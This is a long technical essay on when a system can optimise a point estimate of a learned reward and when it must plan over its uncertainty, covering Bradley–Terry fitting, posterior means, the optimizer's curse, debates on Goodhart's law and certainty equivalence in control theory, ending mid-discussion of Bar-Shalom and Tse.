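# When an AI can safely optimise a point estimate of a learned reward, and when it must plan over its uncertainty

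## Learned rewards, point estimates and posteriors

A learned reward, also called a reward model, is a function that gives each outcome a number and that developers fit to human judgments or other data. They need one for tasks that, unlike games, have no scoring rule anyone can write down, such as answering helpfully or driving considerately. An AI system then searches for outcomes that the function scores highly. The true reward is what the designers want maximised, but the system never observes it.

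A reward learned from finite data is an estimate, and other reward functions would fit the same data about as well. The system can ignore this and optimise its best guess as if it were exact. Or it can plan over the range of rewards that the evidence leaves open, and so avoid, for example, an answer that scores very well under the best guess but terribly under another reward function that is almost as plausible. A robot that estimates how dangerous an action is faces the same choice. Optimising the best guess is much simpler and works just as well in some problems, but it fails badly in others.

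It is natural to optimise a point estimate when, as is usual, one process learns what to achieve by fitting a reward and another learns how to achieve it by optimising that reward. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed this separation in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind ChatGPT, works this way. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps: developers train a language model to respond to users' questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and then optimise the language model against that reward model. In current practice, RLHF is one part of a longer sequence that also includes reinforcement learning on "verifiable" tasks, such as mathematics problems whose answers a program can check.

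### From comparisons to a reward

People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to mark each out of ten, so the data are mostly comparisons. The standard way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which Zermelo introduced in 1929 for ranking players and Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952. If r(a) and r(b) are the rewards of two options, the model sets

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

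With r(a) = 2 and r(b) = 1, the formula gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. Equal rewards give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. The formula depends only on the difference, so rewards of 102 and 101 also give about 73%, and comparisons cannot determine where zero lies on the scale. In language models, comparisons leave a separate constant undetermined for each prompt, which is why the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute utility.

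The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, picks the rewards that make people's actual judgments most probable. This means maximising the sum of log P(winner preferred to loser) over all comparisons. If a beats b in seven comparisons out of ten, the best-fitting gap between their rewards is log(7/3), about 0.85, which gives a 70% chance that a wins. For a language model, r is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response, and all comparisons share this one function. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that sharing lets the fitted function predict preferences between responses that nobody has compared. An optimiser depends on this, because most of the responses it considers will be new.

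The Bradley–Terry model can also be wrong in a way that more data will not fix. It implies one consistent ordering of all the options, so no set of scores can reproduce preferences that run in a circle, as in the rock–paper–scissors example given by Fang and colleagues. The model assumes a lot, since it has to produce all 45 pairwise win probabilities for ten options from nine free numbers.

### Three different objects

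"The estimate" of a reward can mean several things, and a small example shows how they differ. One reference response has its score fixed at zero. Judges compare option A with it twice, and A wins both times. They compare option B with it ten times, and B wins nine.

The maximum-likelihood estimate for B is log(9/1), about 2.20. For A, a higher score always makes two straight wins more probable, so the estimate is infinite, which is a known defect of the method. Ford proved in 1957 that a unique finite fit exists if and only if, however the options are divided into two groups, some member of each group has beaten some member of the other. A has never lost, so the condition fails here. Taken at face value, maximum likelihood ranks A above B on the basis of two comparisons.

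*Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (Newman, 2022) traces the problem to an assumption hidden in maximising the likelihood, which amounts to treating all scores, however enormous, as equally plausible beforehand. Nearly all of that range lies at enormous values. Newman instead suggests a prior (a distribution describing what one believes before seeing the data) that treats every probability of beating the average option, from 0 to 1, as equally likely.

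We substitute the reference response for the average option and use Bayes' rule to combine this prior with the wins and losses. This gives the posterior, a probability distribution over each option's score given the evidence. The average of that distribution is the posterior mean. For this prior, the mean after w wins and l losses is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/w) − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/l). Option A gets 1 + 1/2 = 1.50 and option B gets 2.83 − 1 = 1.83, so B now ranks above A.

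| Option | Record against the reference | Maximum-likelihood score | Posterior mean score | Posterior chance of being worse than the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 wins, 0 losses | infinite | 1.50 | 12.5% |
| B | 9 wins, 1 loss | 2.20 | 1.83 | 0.6% |

Computing the last column requires the whole posterior. The two means, 1.50 and 1.83, are fairly close, but A is about twenty times as likely as B to be worse than the reference. The posterior also gives a 40% chance that A is better than B. These probabilities are useful to a planner that is meant to avoid bad responses or can ask for more comparisons before it chooses, and a single score per option doesn't contain them.

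Some methods report the peak of the posterior, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, instead of its average. *Ranking with multiple types of pairwise comparisons* (2022) cautions that the peak depends on the scale used to measure strength. In the example, the peak over scores is at 1.10 for A and 1.61 for B, so B ranks higher. The peak over win probabilities is at 100% for A and 90% for B, so A ranks higher, even though the beliefs are the same. Rankings by average can also change with the scale. An option C with 15 wins and 4 losses has a higher average win probability than A (76.2% against 75%) but a lower average score (1.23 against 1.50). Designers therefore have to choose a scale before "the average reward" is well defined.

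Working with posteriors is established practice in some fields. In robotics, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) keeps a posterior over the parameters of a reward learned from people's rankings, and extracts a point estimate when it needs a prediction. Engineers cannot feasibly compute an exact posterior for a large neural network, so they approximate it. Even an exact posterior covers only the uncertainty that the model allows for. If real preferences are circular, a Bradley–Terry posterior will still narrow, with more data, around scores that cannot represent them.

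### How a system optimises a learned reward

A policy assigns a probability to every possible response to a given prompt. The reference policy is the model from which optimisation starts.

The simplest method is best-of-N, which involves no training. In the version that Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) analyse in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, the system draws N responses independently from the reference policy, scores each with the learned reward, and returns the one with the highest score. Raising N optimises the learned reward more strongly and moves the system's behaviour further from the reference policy.

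The usual measure of that movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, take the ratio of each response's probability under the new policy to its probability under the reference policy, and average the logarithm of that ratio over responses from the new policy. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree. Researchers long used the formula log N − (N − 1)/N for the divergence of best-of-N, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this is only an upper limit. The limit grows slowly with N, from about 1.8 for N = 16 to 5.9 for N = 1,000, and the true divergence can be far lower. In their example, the reference policy chooses between two equally likely responses, one better than the other. Best-of-N returns the better one with probability 1 − 1/2ᴺ, and the divergence never exceeds log 2, about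 0.69, while the formula grows without limit.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. Plain reward maximisation has an odd optimum here: all probability goes to the single highest-scoring response. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, stress that this collapse would happen even with a perfect reward. Practitioners therefore subtract a penalty for leaving the reference policy, and maximise

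(average learned reward) − β × (KL divergence from the reference policy),

where the positive number β sets the price of moving away. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives the same objective for rewards from human preferences and for rewards from automatic checkers. Its solution has a closed form:

new probability of a response = (reference probability) × exp(reward/β) / Z,

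where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reference policy gives response a 90% and response b 10%, and the learned rewards are 0 and 2. With β = 1, b's weight rises from 0.1 to 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74, and after rescaling b has a probability of 45%. With β = 0.5 it has 86%, and as β shrinks towards zero it approaches 100%. A response to which the reference policy gives no probability stays at zero whatever its reward.

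Comparisons leave undetermined a constant added to every reward for a prompt, but this constant doesn't affect the result of either method. Adding 100 to every reward leaves the best-of-N winner unchanged, and the KL-penalised solution is also unchanged once its probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, whereas the KL-penalised solution also depends on the size of the gaps between them.

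The closed-form solution to the KL-penalised objective has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(reward/β) as the evidence, and Korbak and colleagues call the result a posterior. This posterior is a distribution over responses, computed from a single fixed reward function. A system that optimises the objective with a fitted reward is therefore still optimising a point estimate, and it may spread its probability over many responses without representing any uncertainty about their value.

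### Regret, and when a best guess is enough

The standard measure of what a method loses is regret, the expected true reward of the best available policy minus that of the policy in use. If the true scores in the earlier example were 0.5 for A and 2 for B, a system that followed maximum likelihood would choose A and have a regret of 1.5. A sound method can still have regret on a given occasion. On the evidence in that example, B is the better bet if the score is what matters, but choosing it has a 40% probability of being wrong. Papers also define value differently. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) measures true reward alone, while *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the KL penalty from the value of both policies before comparing them.

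The two papers seem to contradict each other. Zhu and colleagues fit a reward by maximum likelihood and let the policy choose whatever scores highest. They construct cases where the expected regret stays at 0.1 or more however many comparisons are collected, while a more cautious use of the same data steadily reduces it. Wu and colleagues also fit by maximum likelihood and use the estimate "as is" in the KL-penalised problem, but they prove guarantees of the same order as those for methods that adjust the estimate for uncertainty. Both results are theorems, so the difference must come from the problems they study.

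In control theory, the mathematics of steering systems such as aircraft and chemical plants, acting on the best guess is called certainty equivalence. The term can refer to a practice or to a property of a problem. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) uses it for the practice of designing a policy by "treating the fitted model as the truth". *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) uses it for the property, which a problem has if the optimal controller may treat the estimate as though it were the true state. The practice can be applied to any problem, but it is optimal only if the problem has the property. The choice of estimate also matters, as options A and B show.

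No general test yet exists for whether acting on a point estimate is optimal. Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, note that it is optimal in one classic family of control problems and generally suboptimal outside it, and that a transparent account of when it is optimal is still missing. The literature does identify several features that bear on the answer. The first is how the unknown quantity enters the objective, since an average may not preserve everything the choice depends on. The second is how widely the system searches, because a wider search has more chances to find places where the learned reward is too high. The third is where the data lie relative to the responses a good policy would choose. The fourth is whether the system chooses once or will learn more before it has to commit, sometimes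 as a result of its own actions.

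## When the average reward is all a planner needs

If a planner knows how its actions affect the world and is uncertain only about the reward, it needs only the posterior mean of the reward to maximise expected total reward. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) proved this in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which studies how to infer an expert's goals from the expert's behaviour.

### Why the mean is enough

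The setting is a Markov decision process, the standard model of making decisions step by step. At each step the system takes an action, and the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. Each state s has a reward R(s), and later rewards are discounted, meaning they count for less by a constant factor per step. A policy picks an action for every state, and its value is the average discounted total reward it collects.

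To compute that value, count how often the policy visits each state on average, with later visits discounted, and call the count w(s). Then

value = w(s₁) × R(s₁) + w(s₂) × R(s₂) + …

The counts depend on the policy and on how the world works, but not on the reward. When the reward is uncertain, each count is still a fixed number, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. So

average value over the posterior = w(s₁) × (mean of R(s₁)) + w(s₂) × (mean of R(s₂)) + …

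The right-hand side is the value the policy would have if the posterior mean were the true reward. The equality holds for every policy, so the policy that is best on average over the posterior is also the best policy for the mean reward.

Suppose a robot has to cross a garden. There is a 70% probability that the penalty for driving over the lawn is 1 per square, and a 30% probability that the lawn is newly seeded and the penalty is 10 per square. The mean penalty is 3.7 per square.

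| Route | Time cost | Lawn squares, on average | Total if a square costs 1 | Total if a square costs 10 | Average of the two totals | Total at the mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across | 0 | 2 | 2 | 20 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Past the corner | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 8 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Around the lawn | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The last two columns agree, as the proof shows they must. A robot that optimised the most probable reward would drive straight across, at an average cost of 7.4. The route past the corner is the best on average, though not under either possible reward, and a robot that plans with only the mean reward will choose it. So a planner with a point estimate can still hedge, provided the estimate is the mean.

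The same argument applies to language models. The KL penalty doesn't involve the reward, so averaging over the posterior leaves it unchanged, and the optimal policy is the usual closed-form solution with the posterior mean as its reward. In best-of-N, the best candidate is the one with the highest posterior mean. The result also implies that rewards must be averaged on the scale on which they add up to the total that the designers want to maximise.

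Ramachandran and Amir state their theorem more broadly than their proof allows. They compute how much a policy loses from each starting state and combine these losses with a p-norm, which adds them up when p = 1 and gives more weight to the largest ones when p is higher. They claim that planning with the mean reward is optimal for every p. The proof works for any single starting state and for p = 1, but a small example shows that the claim can fail for larger p. Take two starting states and two equally likely reward functions, R₁ and R₂. From the first state, action a loses 1 if R₁ is true and action b loses 1.1 if R₂ is true. From the second state, action c loses 1 if R₂ is true and action d loses 1.1 if R₁ is true. The mean reward favours a and c, so exactly one starting state loses 1 whichever reward is true. With a and d, both losses occur under R₁ and none under R₂. The average total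 loss rises slightly, from 1 to 1.05, but the average largest loss drops from 1 to 0.55.

Ramachandran and Amir also compared their method, which estimates the posterior mean by sampling, with an earlier algorithm by Ng and Russell on random simulated worlds with 10 to 1,000 states. Policies based on the posterior mean lost less under the true reward. This gain may partly reflect an advantage of the mean over the peak, since Ramachandran and Amir show that the earlier algorithm is equivalent to taking the peak of a posterior when the expert behaves optimally and the algorithm is given the expert's whole policy. But the simulated experts were imperfect, so some of the gain may have come from the Bayesian method's allowance for mistakes.

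### What the result requires

The planner has to be risk-neutral, meaning that it maximises only expected total reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) computes a posterior over rewards but uses a risk-averse planner, because maximising expected reward would discard everything in the posterior except its mean.

The visit counts must also not vary with the unknown reward. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, Spaan and colleagues, 2022) relies on linearity when only the reward is learned, and extends the method separately to learned dynamics, the rules by which actions change the state. If the dynamics are uncertain but independent of the reward, the mean reward is still sufficient, although the planner has to average the visit counts over the possible dynamics. The mean reward is not sufficient if the dynamics and reward are linked. Suppose a parcel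 is equally likely to be glass, which the robot drops 20% of the time for a penalty of 10, or cardboard, which it drops 4% of the time for a penalty of 1. The expected penalty for carrying the parcel is 1.02. Multiplying the average chance of a drop, 12%, by the average penalty, 5.5, gives only 0.66, because this ignores that glass is both more likely to be dropped and worse to drop.

Another requirement is that the planner receives no later evidence that could change what it does. If a sign at the garden gate told the robot whether the lawn was newly seeded, it could drive straight across or go around accordingly, and its average cost would fall from 4.85 to 2.9. A robot that plans with only the mean cost of 3.7 has no reason to look for the sign. Dearden, Friedman and Andre (1999), in *Model based Bayesian Exploration*, observe that point estimates of how an environment works are often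 close to the Bayesian mean, but lack the information about uncertainty that a learner needs to decide what to try next.

Finally, the posterior has to be sound. The theorem takes a probability distribution over rewards as given and identifies the best policy under that distribution. If the distribution is wrong, the policy can be bad under the true reward, and the proof doesn't limit how bad.

### Maximum likelihood and the optimizer's curse

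The theorem covers the posterior mean, but developers usually fit rewards by maximum likelihood. The two estimates can be far apart, as with the option that had two straight wins. A less obvious problem remains even when the maximum-likelihood estimate is finite and unbiased, meaning that its errors average to zero for any fixed true value.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, consider three options that are all worth exactly zero. An analyst estimates each one with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation 1 and picks the highest estimate. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85 because picking the highest favours estimates with positive errors. The analyst should therefore expect the chosen option to be worth 0.85 less than its estimate.

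The effect shrinks when the options really differ, though more slowly than the paper first reported. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a *Correction* to the original, traced the mistake to their simulation. These are some of the corrected figures for three options with evenly spaced true values:

| Gap between neighbouring true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
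| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

At a gap of 1, the original paper gave an expected disappointment of 0.22, less than half the correct value. Expected disappointment grows with the number of options. Muehlhauser (2011) notes in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* that it is about two standard deviations with 30 equal options.

Gelman (2026) stresses in *The optimizer's curse* that an optimiser can choose well and still be too optimistic about the result. This is right if the options look equally good beforehand and the errors are equally large, because correcting the estimates then shrinks them all in the same proportion and keeps their order. If some estimates are noisier than others, the correction can change the order.

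Suppose that true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Option A has an estimate of 2, with an error of standard deviation 1. Option B has an estimate of 4, with an error of standard deviation 3. For an estimate x with error standard deviation s, Bayes' rule gives

posterior mean = x / (1 + s²).

The posterior mean is 2/2 = 1.0 for A and 4/10 = 0.4 for B. A planner using maximum likelihood chooses B, while one using the posterior mean chooses A. The first planner expects a reward of 4 but gets 0.4 on average, when A would have given it 1.0 on average. B's maximum-likelihood estimate would have to be 10 for its posterior mean to equal A's. B still has about a 31% chance of being the better option.

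Statisticians call this correction shrinkage because it pulls each estimate towards the prior mean, and pulls noisier estimates harder. If the prior is right, shrinkage removes the expected disappointment entirely. An option's posterior mean is its average true value across all the situations that would have produced the same data. The planner makes the same choice in all of those situations because its choice depends only on the data. The chosen option's true value therefore equals the planner's prediction on average, however many options there were. An unbiased estimate doesn't guarantee this, because its errors average to zero when the true value is fixed and the noise varies, whereas a planner with a high estimate must account for how the true value varies given that estimate.

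### Does averaging dispose of Goodhart's law?

Goodhart's law, in the broad sense common in AI safety, is that a measure stops being a good guide once someone optimises it hard enough. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish several mechanisms. In the "regressional" kind, the measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for noise. The optimizer's curse is an example. In the "extremal" kind, very high values of the measure occur in unusual circumstances, where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. In the causal kind, acting on the measure doesn't affect the goal, and in the adversarial kind, somebody games the measure.

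Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has argued in a series of posts that a planner can largely avoid these problems by averaging over possible rewards. In *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, he argues that ordinary expected-utility maximisation works as long as it includes all our uncertainty and knowledge.

Armstrong thinks some behaviour that looks like a Goodhart failure is correct. In one of his examples, a robot moves along a row of three squares. With probability 50.1% the true reward is one point for each turn in the left square, and with probability 49.9% it is one point for each turn in the right square. The robot maximises its expected reward by going left and staying there for ever, even though the probabilities are almost equal. Shuttling back and forth would put it in the middle square for half its turns and earn only a quarter of a point per turn under either reward.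 Even people who wanted the right-hand reward would prefer the robot to commit to one side if they didn't yet know which side would be slightly more probable, since that gives them an even chance of a full point per turn.

Armstrong thinks the behaviour alarms people because their real values have features the example lacks, such as diminishing returns and room for compromise. If each further visit to a square is worth slightly less than the last, the robot keeps returning to both squares. The linearity theorem still applies as long as the state includes a record of past visits, because returns can diminish in visits and still be linear in the unknown reward function. Compromise becomes possible with an extra square that earns 0.7 per turn if the left-hand reward is true and 0.5 if the right-hand one is. Its average is about 0.60, against 0.501 for staying left, so a robot that averages over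 the two rewards will move there, while one that optimised only the most probable reward would stay left.

*All I know is Goodhart*, another of the posts, shows that maximising a flawed measure is optimal when the true reward is equally likely to deviate from it by the same amount in either of two opposite directions. This follows directly from the linearity theorem. Say a factory should make nails, but its measure counts pieces of metal. The true reward might be the number of nails, or it might, in principle, be twice the number of pieces minus the number of nails. If both are equally likely, their mean is the number of pieces, so a plan that makes 100 useless pieces beats one that makes 60 good nails by 100 to 60. With 80% probability on the nail reward, the useless pieces lose by 40 to 60. Nobody seriously believes in the second reward, so anyone who worries about Goodhart's law already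 has information that should move the mean away from the measure, and the planner goes wrong if its designers leave that information out.

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Abram Demski (2019) withdrew his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning overcomes at least the regressional kind of Goodhart's law. He begins with the worry that a weighted average of somewhat wrong reward functions is itself a somewhat wrong reward function. The average may withstand more optimisation than any one of its components, but he asks why it wouldn't eventually break down too.

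His more precise argument is that the true reward is guaranteed to influence the choice only if its probability, or weight, is above one half. Put every reward function on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that some available option scores 1 under the true reward, which has weight w. The option with the highest average must then score at least 2 − 1/w under the true reward. That guarantees 0.89 for w = 0.9 and 0.33 for w = 0.6. For w = 0.5 or less it guarantees nothing, because the optimiser could find an option that is perfect under all the other reward functions and worthless under the true one.

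Armstrong replied in the comments that the worst case assumes a true reward roughly linear in resources. If losing something important causes a steep drop in the true reward, the average will reflect that drop. Demski agreed that the argument needed further assumptions. He also expected the surviving reward functions to have a lot in common, because they all have to fit the same data, but he doubted this would be enough.

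Suppose a planner has ten equally likely reward functions and a familiar plan that scores 0.8 under all of them. An exotic plan scores 1 under nine and 0 under the tenth, so its average is 0.9 and the planner chooses it. In Demski's phrase, the tenth function has been "out-voted". If the tenth function gave the exotic plan any score below −1, the planner would choose the familiar plan, which is Armstrong's point about steep losses. The choice therefore depends on how low the tenth score is, and designers who rescale every reward function to run from 0 to 1 may remove the large penalty that would have ruled out the exotic plan.

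Choosing the exotic plan may still be reasonable. If the ten functions are equally likely, it has a 90% chance of being better, and it is better on average. Demski doesn't deny that maximising expected reward may be right, but he points out alternatives, such as multiplying the scores together with the probabilities as exponents, which would reject any plan that even one candidate scores at zero. He is concerned about where the probabilities come from. The candidates give similar scores to plans like those people have judged, but their scores for unfamiliar plans vary widely, and a strong optimiser searches among the unfamiliar plans because there are more of them. Nine reward functions fitted to the same data may also share an error, which would make their agreement much weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent estimates.

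### How good the posterior has to be

Armstrong and Demski therefore agree more than the titles of their posts suggest. Both accept that averaging is right if the probabilities are accurate, which leaves the practical question of how much goes wrong when they are inaccurate.

In the example with options A and B, suppose the planner assumes that true values have a standard deviation of 3, when it is really 1. Its posterior means become 1.8 for A and 2.0 for B, so it chooses B, expects 2.0 and gets 0.4 on average. The planner applies Bayesian reasoning correctly to its prior, but it makes the same choice as maximum likelihood and is still predictably disappointed. It prefers B whenever the assumed standard deviation exceeds about 2.65. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) makes the general point that the Bayesian guarantee against disappointment fails when the planner's prior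 differs from the true one.

Data can correct this error. The variance of a set of estimates is the variance of the true values plus the variance of the noise. If many options with noise of standard deviation 3 have estimates with a variance of about 10, subtracting 9 leaves a variance of about 1 for the true values, which can show the planner that its prior was too wide. Hierarchical Bayesian methods do this systematically by learning the prior from the whole collection of options. Smith and Winkler recommend them as a remedy for the optimiser's curse, as do Gelman, Rogard and Lu. Demski prefers calibration, the requirement that no one could improve the estimates by systematically raising or lowering them. A system whose high estimates have often proved too high will learn to lower them. He notes that this works for the regressional kind of Goodhart's law, but offers little assurance about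 extreme values that the system has rarely met.

The prior matters most where the data are thin. With an error of standard deviation 0.1, an estimate of 2 shrinks to 1.98 under the narrow prior and stays at 2.00 under the wide one, so the choice of prior hardly matters. But optimal actions often lie where designers have few observations of the true value, so the planner depends heavily on prior beliefs about how reliable its measure is. An *AISC team report* (2023), from the AI Safety Camp research programme, gives this as a reason why Bayesian averaging can't overcome Goodhart's law in practice, even though it would be optimal with an ideal distribution. This seems to be the strongest form of the objection, because it applies even when the prior was chosen sensibly.

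More data will not help if the true reward is missing from the set. Any average of reward functions that ignore noise at night also ignores noise at night. Bayesian guarantees usually assume "realizability", meaning that at least one hypothesis in the set is correct, and Demski points out that without it beliefs may never settle as evidence accumulates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example from their experiments with a robot crossing different kinds of terrain, in which they used rewards that are linear in the robot's observations. If those observations were the red, green and blue values of each terrain's colour, probably no weighting of the three numbers would represent the true reward well, and their method could not be expected to work.

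Armstrong accepts that realizability is necessary. In 2019 he proposed defining human preferences as the output of a specified procedure for interpreting what people do, so that the correct reward is in the set by construction. The difficulty then lies in choosing the procedure, and Demski replied that people don't quite have a utility function for such a procedure to find. In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), Armstrong concedes that the problem will always remain if designers miss some of the key variables. He still prefers averaging to general caution, arguing that if a cautious rule works there must be a reason, and the designers can build that reason into the probabilities. That is a fair reply when they can state the reason. But a rule such as staying close to familiar behaviour can also protect against a variable that nobody has thought of, and so nobody has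 given a probability.

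## When estimation and control can be separated

The averaging result for rewards assumed that the planner receives no further evidence once it has started. An older result from control theory allows evidence to keep arriving, for systems with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian (normally distributed) noise. These are called linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problems. The controller receives only noisy measurements of the system's state, such as an aircraft's position and speed. *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited* (Derpich and Yüksel, 2022) states that the best controller applies the rule it would use if it saw the state exactly, but replaces the state with the state's posterior mean given all the measurements so far.

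Engineers can therefore design the estimator and the control rule separately. According to the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), the gain that turns an estimate into an action depends on the dynamics, actuators and cost function, while the gain that sets how far a new measurement moves the estimate depends on the dynamics, sensors, noise and initial uncertainty. If a sensor becomes noisier, engineers have to change the estimator but can keep the control rule.

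### A cart and two pushes

A small example shows why this works. A cart is at an unknown distance x₀ from where it should be. The controller gives it two pushes, u₀ and u₁, and after each one a random disturbance with mean zero and variance W moves the cart a little:

x₁ = x₀ + u₀ + w₀, and x₂ = x₁ + u₁ + w₁.

The controller's objective is to minimise the expected value of u₀² + u₁² + x₂², which penalises both pushing and ending away from zero. The controller takes a noisy reading before each push. Its belief about x₀ has mean m₀ and variance V₀, and its belief about x₁ after the second reading has mean m₁ and variance V₁.

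Take the last push first. The average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance, so the expected remaining cost is

u₁² + (m₁ + u₁)² + V₁ + W.

The best push is u₁ = −m₁/2, which leaves a cost of m₁²/2 + V₁ + W. A controller that saw x₁ exactly would use the same rule with x₁ in place of m₁, pushing −x₁/2.

At the first push, the controller doesn't yet know m₁. But the average of m₁² plus V₁ equals the average of x₁², which is (m₀ + u₀)² + V₀ + W. Substituting this gives the total expected cost:

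u₀² + (m₀ + u₀)²/2 + V₀/2 + V₁/2 + 3W/2.

Only the first two terms contain the push, so the best choice is u₀ = −m₀/3, whatever the variances are. This relies on V₁ not depending on u₀. The push is known, so it shifts the cart and the estimate by the same amount and cancels out of the error. With a sensor whose error has variance S, V₁ = (V₀ + W)S/(V₀ + W + S), which doesn't contain u₀.

If the cart's estimated distance is 6, the numbers are as follows.

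| Situation | First push | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Position seen exactly, no disturbances | −2 | 12 |
| Position seen exactly, disturbances with W = 2 | −2 | 15 |
| Same disturbances, V₀ = 4 and a sensor with S = 3 | −2 | 18 |

Uncertainty raises the cost by half without changing the push. QuantEcon's lecture *Certainty Equivalence* shows the same effect in a problem with no final step by varying the standard deviation of the disturbances from 0 to 3. The controller always pushes back by about 0.52 for each unit of distance, while the extra cost grows in proportion to the variance, from zero to about 250.

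Derpich and Yüksel note that separation also holds for linear systems and sensors with non-Gaussian noise, although the posterior mean is then harder to compute. The main difficulty is proving that the controller's actions don't affect its estimation error. Georgiou and Lindquist (2011) report in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* that early authors often assumed this without checking. In continuous time, a nonlinear control rule makes the measurements non-Gaussian, and it takes a careful argument to show that such a rule can't extract extra information from them. The usual discrete-time problems, including the cart, avoid this complication.

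### Simon, Theil and a learned target

Economists proved a version of the result first. Herbert Simon published it in Econometrica in 1956, and Theil (1957), in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, considered the first of several periods. Under certain conditions, the action to take in that period is the same whether the planner fully accounts for uncertainty or sets every uncertain quantity to its mean. In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Theil credits the first-period theorem to Simon and describes the method as optimising as if there were no uncertainty, then replacing the random variables in the answer with their expectations. One early application was to a paint factory. If its costs are quadratic, the factory should produce this month what it would produce if future demand were certain to match the forecast, and revise the plan when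 the forecast changes.

Hansen and Sargent (2004) point out in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"* that the planner still prefers less uncertainty to more, but can't do anything about it by acting differently.

The same algebra applies to a learned goal. Suppose the cost is the squared distance between an outcome x and a target r that the system is unsure of. Then

average of (x − r)² = (x − mean of r)² + variance of r.

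The variance is constant, so the system should aim at the mean target. Suppose a heating controller assigns 80% probability to the occupants wanting 18 °C and 20% to their wanting 23 °C. The mean is 19 °C and the variance is 4. Setting 19 °C gives an expected squared error of 4, while setting 18 °C, the most probable target, gives 5.

This is a stronger shortcut than the one Ramachandran and Amir proved. Their theorem lets a planner replace many possible reward functions with their average. Here the quadratic cost lets the planner replace many possible targets with the average target, which contains much less information. If the cost were the number of degrees between the temperature and the target, 18 would be better than 19, with an expected cost of 1.0 instead of 1.6. If the cost were still quadratic but the occupants would mind a miss nine times as much when they want 23, the average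 cost would be lowest at about 21.5. In both cases, averaging the reward functions still gives the right setting, but averaging the targets doesn't.

A quadratic cost is sufficient for the shortcut but not necessary. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the cost is the fourth power of the distance between the action and the target, and the belief about the target is normal with variance V. If d is the distance between the action and the mean target, the expected cost is d⁴ + 6Vd² + 3V², which is lowest at d = 0, as it would be with a quadratic cost. But because V multiplies d², greater uncertainty increases the added cost of acting away from the mean. If the action itself also had a cost, the best action would depend on V.

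With quadratic costs, the shortcut still works when the controller will learn about the target later. Suppose the cart has no disturbances and an unknown target with mean m and variance V. If the controller never learns the target, its minimum expected cost is (x₀ − m)²/3 + V. If it learns the target between the two pushes, the minimum is (x₀ − m)²/3 + V/2. Learning the target lowers the expected cost by V/2, but expecting to learn it doesn't change the best first push, which closes a third of the estimated gap in both cases.

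### When an action changes what the controller will know

In the cart example, the step that can fail is the claim that V₁ doesn't depend on the push. Suppose any push of 2.5 or more also switched on a perfect sensor, reducing V₁ from 2 to 0. The certainty-equivalent push of 2 would still give a total cost of 18, but a push of 2.5 would give 17.4, because the better reading lowers the cost by more than the extra effort raises it.

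Control theorists say that such an action has a dual effect: it changes both the state and how uncertain the controller will be about the state. *Dual effect, certainty equivalence, and separation in stochastic control* (Bar-Shalom and Tse, 1974) considers systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs but possibly nonlinear sensors. It proves that certainty equivalence is optimal for every choice of cost weights if and only if past actions never affect the covariance of the estimation error (the variance, when the state is a single number).

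The first half is correct, and it widened the class of problems in which engineers could safely use certainty equivalence. Almost fifty years later, Derpich and Yüksel found an error in the proof of the second half. Bar-Shalom and Tse had argued that if an action affects future uncertainty, certainty equivalence can be optimal only if the certainty-equivalent action also minimises the loss from that uncertainty. They reasoned that this can't hold for every penalty the designer might place on acting, because changing the penalty changes the certainty-equivalent action but not the loss from future uncertainty. However, when the estimated state is zero, the certainty-equivalent action is zero whatever the penalty.

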